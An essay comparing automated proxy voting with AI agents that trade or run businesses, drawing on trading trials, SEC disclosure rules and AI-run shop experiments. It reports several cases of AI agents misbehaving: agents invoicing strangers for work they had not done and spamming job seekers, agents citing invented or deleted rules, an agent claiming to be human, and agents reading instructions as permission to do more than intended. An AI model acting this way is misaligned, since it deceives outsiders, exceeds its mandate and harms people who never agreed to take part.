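Not everyone agrees on who was to blame. The selling firm, Waddell & Reed, said its trades weren't disruptive. *The Flash Crash*, a set of slides based on detailed trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash, because they traded the same way as on the three days before.

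A five-second pause stopped the fall in E-Mini futures. The exchange's software halts trading when it detects that automatic sell orders are about to set each other off, and the CFTC explained that new orders can arrive during the halt. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said that the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders. The older market-wide circuit breakers never triggered. Some shares traded at placeholder prices that nobody had meant to trade at. Exchanges cancelled only the trades more than 60% away from a reference price, and there is no agreed figure for the total loss. The SEC then had exchanges pause trading for five minutes in any share in the program whose price moved 10% within five minutes.

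These cases involved fixed programs, so they are evidence about continuous automatic action in general, not about AI in particular. They are also extreme. Knight's software made about 1,500 trades a second, while the hypothetical agent places about five orders a minute, which leaves people much more time to step in.

### Trials of AI agents that trade

Alpha Arena, the best-known contest for AI traders, gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. No human intervened, according to *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, by the organizer, Nof1. The first season lasted just over two weeks and ended on November 3, 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final balances of $12,231 for Qwen3 Max and $10,489 for DeepSeek. The other four models finished with between $4,126 and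 $5,799, so the six together lost about 30% of their money. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* puts ChatGPT's loss at 63%, slightly more than the 59% implied by ForkLog's figures.

Two weeks of trading with one account per model can't separate skill from luck. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured the effect of luck by running agents repeatedly on past prices from a rally, a bear market and a crash. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. An owner could easily attribute the invented fund's 4.9% loss over a year to chance.

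The largest trial ran for 21 days in February and March 2026, with 3,505 accounts that users funded with their own cryptocurrency. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe the system, which their company DX Research Group built, in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*. Every agent used the same Qwen model and traded 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies with no business behind them. Owners could set preferences, write a strategy or pause the agent, but couldn't choose trades themselves.

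The agents never communicated, but they reacted to one another through the market. On the third day, 1,544 of them bought the same coin within an hour, and each purchase raised the volume and momentum that the next agent saw. Selling also came in waves, the largest of which had 438 sales with a median gap of 9.5 seconds. The herding had limits, since 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute windows in which agents both bought and sold the same coin. Barton and colleagues don't isolate a cause, but think the shared model and prompt probably amplified the waves.

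The group's follow-up, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), reports that the median account lost about half of its value and only 16.2% made a profit. These results are a poor guide to ordinary investing because every trade carried a 2.3% fee and memecoins are extremely risky.

The follow-up also covers a second trial, which began in June 2026 and in which agents traded mostly pretend money at live prices. Their positions used borrowed money, so the exchange would close a position by force if losses ran too high. Three results bear on continuous trading:

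- Agents typically borrowed up to a position of five times their stake, in calm and wild markets alike. Forced closures rose from 0.7% of positions in the calmest sixth of cases to 4.3% in the wildest.
- Over four days in August, agents made money on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange.
- Positions held for more than a day gained 0.23% at the median, while those held for less than an hour lost 0.15%. That might favor slower trading, but agents may also just have closed bad positions sooner.

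Better models might not have helped. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 situations from the trial with Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen models and found no measurable difference in decision quality. When they made the models pick a trade and repeated each situation three times, Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases and the Qwen models in 90 to 95%, whereas a voting rule gives the same answer every time. However, the company studied its own systems. Its simulated trades also left out some costs, so real results would probably have been worse.

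Other trials look better for the agents. Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Trading Loop*, report that a simulated account gained 34.5% between March 11 and August 28, 2026, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. But that account ran on fixed fallback rules, so the gain is weak evidence about the language models in the system. Klement (2026), in *AI cannot pick stocks*, describes a test on past Chinese share prices in which researchers hid the companies' identities so that models couldn't rely on memorized information. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3% and the index gained 36.9%, but Kimi lost 24.2%. An owner's choice of model could therefore have led to a large loss in a rising market.

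Nof1's founder told ThinkAdvisor (2026) that leaving a language model alone with money was still "not a thing yet" in May 2026. But trading with a person in charge is already an ordinary product. *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* (Hong, 2026) reports that Scalable Capital's customers can make trades with a few prompts.

### Continuous action, continuous correction?

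Defenders of AI-managed capital can reply that an agent that acts continuously can also correct its mistakes continuously. If it buys the wrong share, it can sell a minute later, whereas a fund that helps elect the wrong director usually has to wait a year to vote against that director.

Some evidence supports this. In the second DX trial, automatic orders to close a position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain improved results by an average of 0.39 percentage points per position, though the agents still lost money. More than half of the improvement came from avoiding forced closures.

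An automatic stop responds to a falling price, though, so it won't catch an agent's mistaken belief. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that the user had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. A technical error also left 24 of 35 new positions without a stop in one 48-hour period. People can also make a fault worse, as Knight's staff did when they tried to correct one while the system was still running.

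Owners can also correct an agent by changing its instructions, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Adding a single rule about cash to the prompt lowered the share of a GPT-based agent's portfolio held in stocks in all six of Wang's comparisons, by 30.3 percentage points. But in *LiveMACE* (2026), a trial in which five models traded simulated money for about 30 days, scores for following rules ranged from 0.61 to 0.87 out of 1.

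The most successful corrections happened before real money was at stake. In early tests of the first DX system, 57% of the agents' decisions to sell cited rules that nobody had written. The team revised the prompt 24 times over about three weeks, replayed thousands of recorded situations to compare versions, and brought the figure down to 3%. The team had time to find out why the agents were wrong, much as a fund does between voting seasons.

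Reversing a trade also costs money. In the first DX trial, buying a coin and selling it again at the same price lost about 4.5% to fees. A fund that trades shares in large American companies pays far less, but if it places 100 wrong orders in a week, it needs another 100 to undo them, at prices that have moved. Continuous correction works when something independent of the agent catches the error quickly and reversing it is cheap. Pauses would give people more time to catch errors, though they have drawbacks too.

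### Capital that moves slowly

Much capital isn't traded continuously, whoever manages it. Selling an office building takes months of surveys, negotiations and legal work, and selling a stake in a private company may take longer. Buyers, lenders, lawyers and others outside the owner's control have to agree first. If an AI agent managed only such assets, the timing of its decisions would be much closer to that of proxy voting than if it traded shares.

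The slow sale of some assets is a good objection to treating all AI-managed capital as fast, but it applies to buying and selling an asset more than to running it. A company that takes a year to sell may still send invoices, emails and contracts every minute. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None of them earned anything, but one billed strangers a total of $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and another collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam.

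The experiment was short, and its instruction practically encouraged reckless behavior. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. Most of the agents chose to sleep most of the time, one for over 40 hours in a row, so the harm came from short bursts of activity.

Slow assets can also make errors last longer. An agent with authority to sign for a building's owner could, in under a minute, agree to a ten-year lease at half the proper rent, and the owner might have to honor it for the full term.

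## How much power does each kind of delegate hold?

A delegate's power matters as much as its speed, since an agent that acts every second can do little harm if it only decides trivial things. Proxy votes can look nearly trivial because most items pass by wide margins, a single fund's shares rarely change a result, and votes on executive pay don't bind the company. If automatic voting is tolerable for these reasons, it is a poor precedent for AI-managed capital, because an owner hires an agent to make decisions that matter.

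### How often robo-voters decide a result

*Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?* (Matsusaka and Shu, 2023) covers over 65 million votes that 14,582 mutual funds cast between 2008 and 2021. Funds don't generally disclose which proxy advisor they use, so Matsusaka and Shu inferred it from the formatting of the forms funds use to report their votes. They counted a fund family (all the funds of one manager) as a robo-voter if 99% of its votes in a year followed the same source of recommendations.

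By that measure, about a third of fund families were robo-voters in 2021. About 22% of families followed ISS, 4% followed Glass Lewis and 6% followed the company's own management. A stricter cutoff of 99.9% reduces the total to a fifth. Robo-voting became more common until 2013 and has stayed roughly level since.

But robo-voting families tend to be small. They cast around 2% of votes in recent years, and 1.4% in 2021. Their share of the votes exceeded the winning margin in fewer than 2% of elections, so the result would seldom have been different without them. If the invented fund's 30,000 ballot items were typical, robo-voters could have decided fewer than 600 of them.

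Comparing margins with vote shares gives only a rough answer. Suppose an election ends 51% to 49%, and robo-voters cast 2% of the votes, all for the winning side. If they had stayed away, the result would have been a tie, and if they had switched sides, the other side would have won by the same margin. Robo-voters can therefore reverse a result by switching sides even when the gap is nearly twice their share of the vote. But those who follow ISS sometimes oppose those who follow management, and then their votes partly cancel out.

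The figures also understate how much voting is automatic. Matsusaka and Shu left out pension funds, which they suspect do a lot of robo-voting, and funds that follow an advisor only on routine matters. Their method probably also misses most funds that automatically follow a custom policy. They point out that close elections, where robo-voters matter most, may also be the ones with the biggest effect on companies.

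### A rule for a fifth of the shares

Robo-voters have little influence mainly because they own few shares, so their record can't show what effect a large block of shares would have if it followed a rule. In *Mirror Voting*, Hu, Bishop and Partnoy (2026) estimated that effect for index funds, which buy every company in a market index and held an average of 22% of the shares in their data. They recalculated 644,954 votes at 9,451 American companies from 2005 to 2025. For each item, they estimated how the index funds had voted, removed those votes and recast them according to a rule.

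| How index funds would have voted | Results changed | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| In the same proportions as other shareholders | 12 | 0.002% |
| All with the majority of other shareholders | 132 | 0.02% |
| As management recommends | 1,439 | 0.22% |
| Abstaining on everything | 1,996 | 0.31% |
| As Glass Lewis recommends | 2,346 | 0.46% |
| As ISS recommends | 2,890 | 0.51% |

Even if every index fund had voted as ISS recommended, only about one result in 200 would have changed. This is good evidence that most votes aren't close enough for any one delegate to decide. The exceptions are concentrated among management proposals that needed more than a simple majority, such as changes to a company's charter. If index funds had abstained, the result would have changed in 780 of these 7,011 proposals (11%), but in only 49 of 446,412 director elections.

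The 12 changes under proportional mirroring are the most striking result in the table but the least informative. Hu, Bishop and Partnoy assumed that index funds' votes had split in the same way as all the votes at the meeting, rather than observing how the funds voted. Removing votes in those proportions and putting them back in the same proportions can't change the ratio of votes for to votes against.

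A change can then come only from abstentions. On some items a proposal needs a majority of all shares present, including those that abstain. Mirroring converts the index funds' assumed abstentions into votes for and against, which raises support slightly. Let *f*, *a* and *b* be the fractions of shares voting for, voting against and abstaining, and let *s* be the index funds' share of the total. Support then rises from *f* to

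$$f' = (1-s)f + s\,\frac{f}{f+a} = f\left(1 + \frac{s\,b}{f+a}\right)$$

If 49.6% of votes are for a proposal, 46.4% are against, 4% abstain, and index funds hold a quarter of the shares, support rises to 50.1% and the proposal passes instead of failing. In all 12 results that changed, a proposal that had narrowly failed would have passed. No result changed in a version that didn't redistribute abstentions.

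The method therefore can't detect the case that worries critics of index funds. Hu, Bishop and Partnoy give an example in which a director wins with 55% of all votes but only 40% of the other shareholders' votes. Mirroring would have defeated that director, but under their assumption no such case can appear in the data. The estimates for the other rules use the same assumption but probably depend on it less, because those rules move the whole block to one side.

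In a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the researchers wrongly state that all 12 changes were on items where a proxy advisor disagreed with management. Their paper's breakdown puts four of them among the items without such a disagreement. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates are static. Investors and companies might well behave differently if they knew that a fifth of the shares would mirror everyone else's votes.

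### Quorums and abstentions

A shareholder that copies other shareholders' votes still has some power, as Atkinson and Macey show in *Mirroring the Market*. In their example, a company has 100 shares, and an index fund holds 50 of them. Only one of the other 50 shares votes, and it votes in favor of a proposal. The fund copies this 100% support by casting all its shares in favor. The meeting now has 51 shares present, which is enough for a quorum, and the proposal passes even though only one of those votes was based on a view of the proposal.

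Abstentions cause a similar problem when they count in the total. Suppose the other 50 shares are all represented, with 20 voting for, 10 against and 20 abstaining. With 40% support, the proposal would fail on those shareholders' votes alone. But the index fund ignores the abstentions and splits its own 50 shares two to one in favor, so the proposal gets about 53 votes out of 100 and passes.

Atkinson and Macey think an index fund should leave the result as it would be if only the other shareholders existed, which would sometimes require keeping its shares out of the meeting altogether. Hu, Bishop and Partnoy disagree with them mostly about the baseline rather than the arithmetic. They compare mirroring with what actually happened, when index funds were present and voting, and they apply each item's own counting rule.

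A large shareholder that stays away can also leave a meeting without a quorum. Hu, Bishop and Partnoy estimate that about one meeting in ten would have lacked a quorum without index funds. If every company needed only a third of its shares present, the figure would fall to 3.8%, close to the 3% that the SEC cites. A large shareholder therefore influences a meeting whether it votes, abstains or stays away, so a delegate has some power even under a neutral voting rule.

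### Binding and advisory votes

How a vote affects a company depends on the type of vote. In *Defending Shareholder Democracy*, Rodrigues (2026) distinguishes four types and argues that scholars' failure to tell them apart has left shareholders' power open to encroachment by management. For judging a delegate's power, the main distinction is between binding and advisory votes. Director elections and votes on mergers and charter amendments bind the company. Votes on executive pay are advisory, as are most shareholder proposals in the United States, so a board can lawfully ignore them.

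Binding votes have limits too. Shareholders can reject a merger, but under Delaware law they can't start one, because the board has to approve the agreement first. In many board elections, the candidates with the most votes win, so a director without an opponent needs only one vote to keep the seat.

Counting changed results overstates the power of advisory votes in one way, since a board need not act on a defeat. Five of the 12 results that changed under mirroring were votes on pay, and none would have forced a company to pay anyone less. The count also understates their power, because boards often respond to opposition well short of a majority. A delegate that never changes a result can still influence a company by reducing the margin of a victory.

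### What one recommendation can move

In a letter to the SEC about their earlier research, Malenko and Shen (2018) estimate how many votes ISS's recommendations change. Comparing recommendations with voting results can't measure this, because ISS and shareholders may independently oppose a bad pay plan for the same reasons.

The study used a rule that ISS applied to pay votes in 2010 and 2011. ISS compared a company's shareholder returns over one and three years with its industry's median. If both were below the median, ISS examined the company's pay more closely and was more likely to recommend a vote against it. Whether a company lands just above or just below a median is close to chance, so companies on either side should have had similar pay plans. But the probability of a negative recommendation was 10% just above the cutoff and 25% just below it.

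Any sudden drop in support at the cutoff should therefore come from the extra negative recommendations. Since the cutoff changes the recommendation for only 15% of companies, the drop in support has to be divided by 0.15 to get the effect of one recommendation:

$$\text{effect of a negative recommendation} = \frac{\text{change in support at the cutoff}}{\text{change in probability of a negative recommendation}}$$

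Malenko and Shen estimate a fall in support of 25 percentage points, which implies that average support dropped by about 3.75 points at the cutoff. They found no drop in pay votes in 2012, after ISS had abandoned the rule, or in votes on directors, to which the rule had never applied.

Strictly, the estimate applies only to pay votes in those two years at companies near the cutoff. Simple correlations in other samples range from 23 to 29 points. Malenko and Shen think these may be close to the true effect if the bias is as small as in their main sample. ISS's influence on pay votes has since declined, according to Westcott, so 25 points may be too high today.

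ISS could have an effect of 25 points even though robo-voters cast only 2% of the votes, because a fund can follow ISS on a difficult pay vote without following it on 99% of all its votes, and many ISS clients aren't mutual funds. A shift of 25 points usually doesn't change the result. Support for executive pay averaged 91.4% in 2026, and a plan that lost 25 points from there would still pass with about 66%.

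The company would probably notice, though. Malenko and Shen cite research in which opposition above 20% led companies to change their pay practices. They also cite studies by Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe that compared proposals that narrowly passed or failed. Passing raised the share price by 1.3% to 2.4%, depending on the type of proposal, or $130 million to $240 million for a company worth $10 billion.

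Some shareholder votes have decided much more than that. In March 2002, Hewlett-Packard's shareholders approved the purchase of Compaq, a rival computer maker, by about 51.4% to 48.6%. ISS had recommended the deal, and Walter Hewlett, a director and the son of a founder, had campaigned against it. The vote committed the company to a far larger business in personal computers. A block with 1.5% of the votes could have reversed the result by switching sides, and robo-voters cast almost that share of votes in 2021.

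The 2015 board election at DuPont, in which the hedge fund Trian put up its own candidates, was also close. In *Standing Voting Instructions*, Fisch (2017) uses it to argue that small shareholders could sway such contests if they took part. Most votes are low-stakes. Contests like these are rare exceptions, and a delegate usually has only a small part in them.

### Who bears the loss

Votes and trades also put different people's money at risk. The hypothetical fund has about $333,000 in its average company. If its votes narrowly defeated a good proposal and the share price ended up 2.4% lower than it would have been, the fund would lose about $8,000. If the company is worth $10 billion, its shareholders together would lose $240 million. A bad vote mostly harms people other than the owner who delegated it, though one small fund's votes will hardly ever decide the outcome.

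Trading affects the owner first. If an agent puts the maximum 2% of the fund, or $20 million, into a company that goes bankrupt, the owner loses all of it. Other investors may be barely affected, unless the agent is large enough to move prices or many agents make similar trades.

An owner might pay more attention to an AI agent than to a voting rule, because the agent's mistakes cost the owner more. This favors AI-managed capital, but less so for an agent that runs a business, whose mistakes can also hurt workers, suppliers and customers.

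### Residual control rights

A voting delegate can vote for, vote against or abstain on each item on a short ballot. The board puts most of the items there, and shareholders add a few. If a proposal passes, the board and its staff carry it out. An agent that manages capital chooses its own actions and carries them out. Depending on its mandate, it may buy, sell, borrow, sign contracts or hire people.

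In 1986, the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that contracts can't cover everything that might happen, so somebody must have the power to decide whatever a contract leaves open. They called this power a residual right of control, and treated holding it as what it means to own an asset. If a café's contract with its bakery doesn't cover what to do when the oven breaks, the oven's owner decides whether to repair it, replace it or stop baking.

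A proxy only permits its holder to vote, so the shareholder gives up almost no residual control. The exception is that proxy cards usually let the holder vote on unexpected business at the meeting.

By contrast, a mandate to trade or run a business generally lists what the delegate may not do, and the delegate decides the rest. Under the limits from earlier (listed shares only, no borrowing, and no more than 2% of the fund in one company), an agent could sell all 3,000 holdings and put 2% of the fund into each of 50 small banks in the same region. Every purchase would be within the mandate, but a regional property crash could then destroy most of the fund. The owner would surely have forbidden this if they had thought of it.

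Each restriction left out of a mandate adds to what the agent can do. Without the ban on borrowing, the agent could borrow $1 billion, hold $2 billion of shares, and lose all the owner's money if the shares fell by half. Without the restriction to listed shares, it could buy a private company and control that company's staff, prices and debts. A gap in a voting policy can only produce a wrong vote or no vote. An open-ended mandate therefore gives an agent a different kind of power from a voting delegate's, because it allows types of decision that the owner never considered, whereas extra ballots only add more decisions of a known type.

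The wording of a mandate doesn't fully determine how much power a delegate holds either, because someone has to interpret it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone had meant to allow.

One good objection to drawing the line between voting and investing is that some investment mandates leave very little open. An agent that must track an index has almost no discretion over what to buy, so it may have less residual control than an AI system that votes according to its own assessment of each proposal.

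Voting can also give a delegate far more power than usual if it votes enough shares. Whoever votes more than half of a company's shares can normally choose the whole board, which holds residual control over the company. An AI agent that voted a controlling stake could therefore replace the people who sign the company's contracts, even though it would have no power to sign them itself.

Both objections show that residual control matters more than whether a delegate's job is called voting or investing. The contrast still holds in the usual cases, where a voting delegate holds a small part of the votes and an investing agent has real discretion.

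A defender of AI-managed capital can reasonably argue that an AI agent would get only the residual control that a chief executive already has. That argument uses the chief executive as its precedent instead of proxy voting.

### AI agents in charge of shops

Since 2025, several experiments have given AI agents this sort of open-ended control over small businesses. In the first, Anthropic had a version of Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office. According to the instructions quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, Anthropic told the agent to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt "if your money balance goes below $0". The instructions limited the size of orders, but the quoted passage sets no minimum price.

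According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), employees quickly goaded the agent running a shop into selling tungsten cubes and other products at a substantial loss. The shop lost money overall, and at one point the agent claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that a second phase with more powerful models and new tools made a profit, but legal problems and manipulation continued.

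A similar machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom did worse. It went bankrupt after reporters talked the agent into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Someone who manipulates an agent with control over prices can get goods, whereas manipulating a voting system gets them only a vote.

Andon Labs, the startup that worked with Anthropic on the vending machine, went on to larger businesses. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a lead agent acts as chief executive of each one, and other agents handle purchasing, logistics and messages to customers. When the startup's café in Stockholm needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers.

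The café opened in mid-April 2026 with an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, and a budget of just over $21,000. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) reported in May that sales had passed $5,700 but less than $5,000 of the budget remained. Much of the money had been spent on one-time setup costs, so the early figures alone don't show that the business was failing.

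Mona handled much of the setup well. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that it arranged electricity and internet, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It was worse at daily orders, buying 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and, on some days, ordering bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. An Andon Labs staff member blamed the model's limited memory, since it lost track of what it had already bought.

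The agent also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of this and of emails to suppliers marked "EMERGENCY", and objects that such experiments burden outsiders who never agreed to take part. The egg order shows how residual control works in practice. Nobody writing the instructions would have thought to forbid buying eggs, so the decision was left to the agent.

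Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, Andon Market, has a larger budget, $100,000. Its agent, Luna, runs on Claude and chooses the products and prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day, from tinned seafood orders to staff schedules, most without human input. Luna refers harder problems to a "Board". The shop had lost around $13,000 by April, according to the same Bloomberg story in Accounting Today.

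In August, Luna, an AI store manager, moved to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, and someone had to remind it. Even a foolish voting rule can't fail in this way.

People still made the final decision. Luna recommended the dismissal after repeated warnings, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). The founder therefore exaggerated in saying these businesses have no human "decision-makers", at least for the most serious decisions.

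These are small experiments, and Andon Labs earns its money by testing AI models, so it has good reason to publicize odd failures. Profits in Anthropic's second phase suggest that better models and tools can fix some of the problems. But a more capable agent would have just as much power over prices, orders and staff, and an owner would probably trust it with more money.

So far, budgets have kept the losses small. People at Andon Labs, not the agent, made the largest commitment at Andon Market when they signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The lease totals $270,000, nearly three times the agent's budget. If Luna, the agent, had been able to sign leases on the company's behalf, it could have committed the company to owe more than its budget, despite the cap on its cash.

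## What can outsiders see of each delegate's decisions?

A powerful delegate is easier to accept if people other than the owner can check its work. Researchers, journalists, regulators and rival investors often catch faults that an owner misses, but they need information about the delegate's decisions to do so.

If a fund votes against a director who sits on six boards, outsiders might learn the rule (a limit of five boards), the decision (a vote against), the reason (why the fund adopted that limit, or kept to it here) and the result (whether the director kept the seat, and how the company fared). When software applies a written rule, the rule explains most of the decision. The reason matters much more when a person or an AI system judges each case, because the rule may be no more than "serve the client's long-term interest".

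### Form N-PX

Every American mutual fund and nearly every American exchange-traded fund reports its votes once a year on Form N-PX, which the SEC introduced in 2003. Each filing covers votes from July 1 to June 30, and Glass Lewis' *N-PX reporting* gives August 31 as the 2026 deadline. A vote from early July 2025 could therefore go undisclosed for almost 14 months, and one from late June 2026 for about two.

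The form lists each item at each meeting and how the fund voted on it. Until recently it was hard to use because funds described the items in their own words and chose their own table layouts. Since July 2024, the SEC's *Enhanced Reporting of Proxy Votes by Registered Management Investment Companies* (2022) has required funds to copy the wording and order of the company's own proxy card, as Crenshaw (2022), then an SEC commissioner, explained. Funds must also sort items into 14 standard categories and file in a machine-readable format, according to Gensler (2022), then the SEC's chairman.

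Funds must also report how many shares they voted and how many they had lent out and not recalled. A fund can't vote shares it has lent, so one that owns a million shares and has lent out 600,000 can vote only 400,000. The old form would have shown the same vote whether the fund voted 400,000 shares or the full million.

In April 2026 the SEC asked for comments on extending the proxy voting form without major changes, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Proxy Voting Form Alive* (2026). The article puts the funds' outside costs of filing at about $102 million a year.

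### What the form leaves out

Funds held about 32% of American shares at the end of 2021, according to the figure the SEC used. Large investment managers outside that group, including pension funds that run their own portfolios, have to report only their votes on executive pay, so a pension fund need not include its vote on a merger on the form. Managers that had a disclosed policy of not voting for the whole year can file just a cover page, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) points out. Managers can also ask the SEC to keep their reports confidential, which funds can't do, according to K&L Gates' *SEC Finalizes Expanded Proxy Voting Reporting and New Say-On-Pay Reporting Requirements* (2022).

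The SEC also exempts unit investment trusts, which hold a fixed set of shares, reasoning that they mostly use mirror voting and so have little influence on results. Outsiders may soon learn little from more of the votes, because the SEC's December 2026 guidance on agreements not to vote covers quantitative and systematic strategies as well as index funds. A fund with such an agreement would presumably still have to file a form, but it would contain no opinions.

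The form also doesn't require reasons. In May 2026, 81% of the votes at Welltower, a property company, went against an $821 million pay package for its chief executive. Vanguard and Goldman Sachs voted for it. *The Accountability Gap* (2026), an analysis published by the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, looked at 27 pay votes that companies lost that season. Vanguard had supported 17 of the 25 packages it voted on, and Goldman Sachs 19 of 24. The analysis treats this pattern as evidence that the Welltower votes were not an oversight. But a fixed rule in favor of most pay plans would also produce such a pattern, and outsiders can't tell from the votes alone whether a manager applied a rule or reached a considered view. The sample also includes only defeats, so any manager that usually approves pay will appear to disagree with most other shareholders.

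Funds also generally don't name their proxy advisor, and although they publish general voting policies, their custom policies are largely hidden. These hidden policies have misled researchers. Hu and colleagues point out that earlier studies took a departure from the advisor's benchmark recommendations as a sign that a fund had done its own research, but that in their own data, funds with custom policies departed from the benchmark on up to half of some environmental, social and governance proposals even when nobody had opened the ballot.

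### How researchers identified the advisors

Shu (2020) found a way around the missing names by using the old form's inconsistent formatting. Shu noticed that funds rarely prepare their own filings. Voting platforms usually prepare them, and each platform had its own table layout and way of describing proposals.

At Apple's 2019 meeting, for example, BlackRock's filing listed the fifth item as "Disclose Board Diversity and Qualification", while JPMorgan's listed it as "A shareholder proposal entitled True Diversity Board Policy". The platforms host public websites where some clients choose to display their votes, and the descriptions there match those in the filings. Shu compared the two to identify which platform had produced each form. Funds that vote through ISS's or Glass Lewis's platform also buy that firm's advice, so Shu could usually infer the advisor from the platform.

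The method cannot always identify which advisors a fund used. Funds on Broadridge's platform, about 5% of the market in 2017, could have used any advisor or none. A very large fund may vote through one advisor's platform but buy research from both. Vanguard used its own format, so Shu relied on its prospectus, which named both firms, and attributed half of Vanguard's assets to each.

The finding that two firms dominate is solid, but estimates of their exact shares are sensitive to such choices. In the 2020 version, ISS's share of the market fell from 74% in 2007 to 63% in 2017. *The proxy advisory industry*, Shu's summary of the version published in 2024, puts ISS at 48% and Glass Lewis at 42% in 2021, and describes ISS's share as stable over the decade.

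Because researchers knew which advisor each investor used, they could measure the advisors' influence. When ISS opposed a director, its customers were 20 percentage points more likely to vote against that director than investors who didn't subscribe. Among funds that bought advice from both ISS and Glass Lewis, those on ISS's platform agreed with ISS 13 points more often, and those on Glass Lewis's platform agreed with Glass Lewis 19 points more often. These funds all had both firms' advice, so the pre-filled ballots on each platform may have swayed their votes. But funds may also have picked the platform of the advisor they already preferred.

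In *Does Proxy Advice Allow Funds to Cast Informed Votes?*, Matsusaka and Shu (2022) counted a vote as informed if the fund had first downloaded documents about the company from the SEC's website. They found that advice didn't reliably lead funds to vote as informed funds did. A download is a rough sign of attention, since staff can read the same documents elsewhere.

The 2024 reform made votes easier to compare, but it probably weakened Shu's method of identifying the advisors behind them. If every fund copies the company's wording into a standard format, the wording and format no longer reveal the platforms' habits.

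### What reports would show about an AI agent's trades

A fund publishes lists of what it owns on Form N-PORT, but no American rule makes it publish its trades. The SEC receives figures for every month, but the public sees only every third month, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) explains. In 2024 the SEC decided to publish all twelve months, then postponed the change. The SEC's February *Proposed Amendments to Form N-PORT Reporting* (2026) would drop that change and keep quarterly publication with a 60-day delay.

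If the invented fund's agent bought a share on January 2 and still held it on March 31, the public would find out at the end of May, but if the agent sold it on March 30, the public would never know. About 125,000 orders would go through between one published list and the next.

Outsiders can learn a little more from other filings. Managers with at least $100 million in American listed shares file their quarter-end holdings on Form 13F within 45 days. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company must normally report it within five business days, though many passive investors get longer. The invented fund can put at most $20 million into one company, so its stake could exceed 5% only in companies worth less than $400 million.

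| | The fund's votes | The fund's trades |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | General policy public, custom policy mostly hidden | Broad strategy and limits in the prospectus |
| Decision | Every vote, once a year | None, only holdings four times a year |
| Reason | Not required | Not required |
| Result | Vote count within days | Fund's value, usually every day |

Outsiders can see less when the money is not in a registered fund. The 13F rules exclude individuals who invest their own money, so a person who gives an AI agent their savings normally reports nothing to the public. Private American companies generally don't publish accounts. Most public information about the café and the shop that Andon Labs' agents run comes from the startup itself and from visiting reporters. None of these forms requires filers to say whether a person or an AI agent made the decisions.

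### Why trades are harder to compare than votes

Outsiders would learn less from even a complete list of trades than from a list of votes, because all shareholders get the same questions on a ballot. At Welltower, every shareholder faced the same pay package on the same day, with the same few possible answers, so anyone could compare Vanguard's vote with that of BlackRock, which voted against.

An agent that trades decides for itself which questions to consider. If it sells $200,000 of a drugmaker's shares, it may have lost confidence in the company, needed cash for a withdrawal, or trimmed a holding that had grown past its limit. Another fund that didn't sell may never have owned the shares. A list of the agent's trades also omits everything it considered and rejected, whereas a voting record shows a choice on every item, even if the choice was to abstain.

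Trading results are easier to measure than voting results, because a fund's return is public and anyone can compare it with an index. Nobody can say what a vote against one director earned. But returns also depend on luck, which alone was enough to give identical agents different returns in Wang's tests.

### Are AI agents opaque?

Nobody can read a decision off a fund manager's brain or the billions of numbers inside an AI model, though people often raise this as an objection to AI agents. A human manager leaves emails, memos and orders. An AI agent's operator can record every document the agent opened, every intermediate step it wrote down and every order it sent, with the time of each.

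The operator can also run the agent again. Suppose an agent bought shares in a bank that sponsors the fund. An investigator could present the same situation 100 times with the bank's name and 100 times without it. If the agent buys 70 times with the name and 40 times without it, the name almost certainly affects its decision, because chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 14 points only one time in 20. A human manager would remember being asked before and would soon guess the purpose.

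Each test case must be run more than once because language models don't always give the same answer, as the DX replays showed. Test cases could still give trading agents a common set of questions, which they otherwise lack. Several agents could receive the same portfolio, news and limits, and outsiders could compare their choices much as they compare proxy votes.

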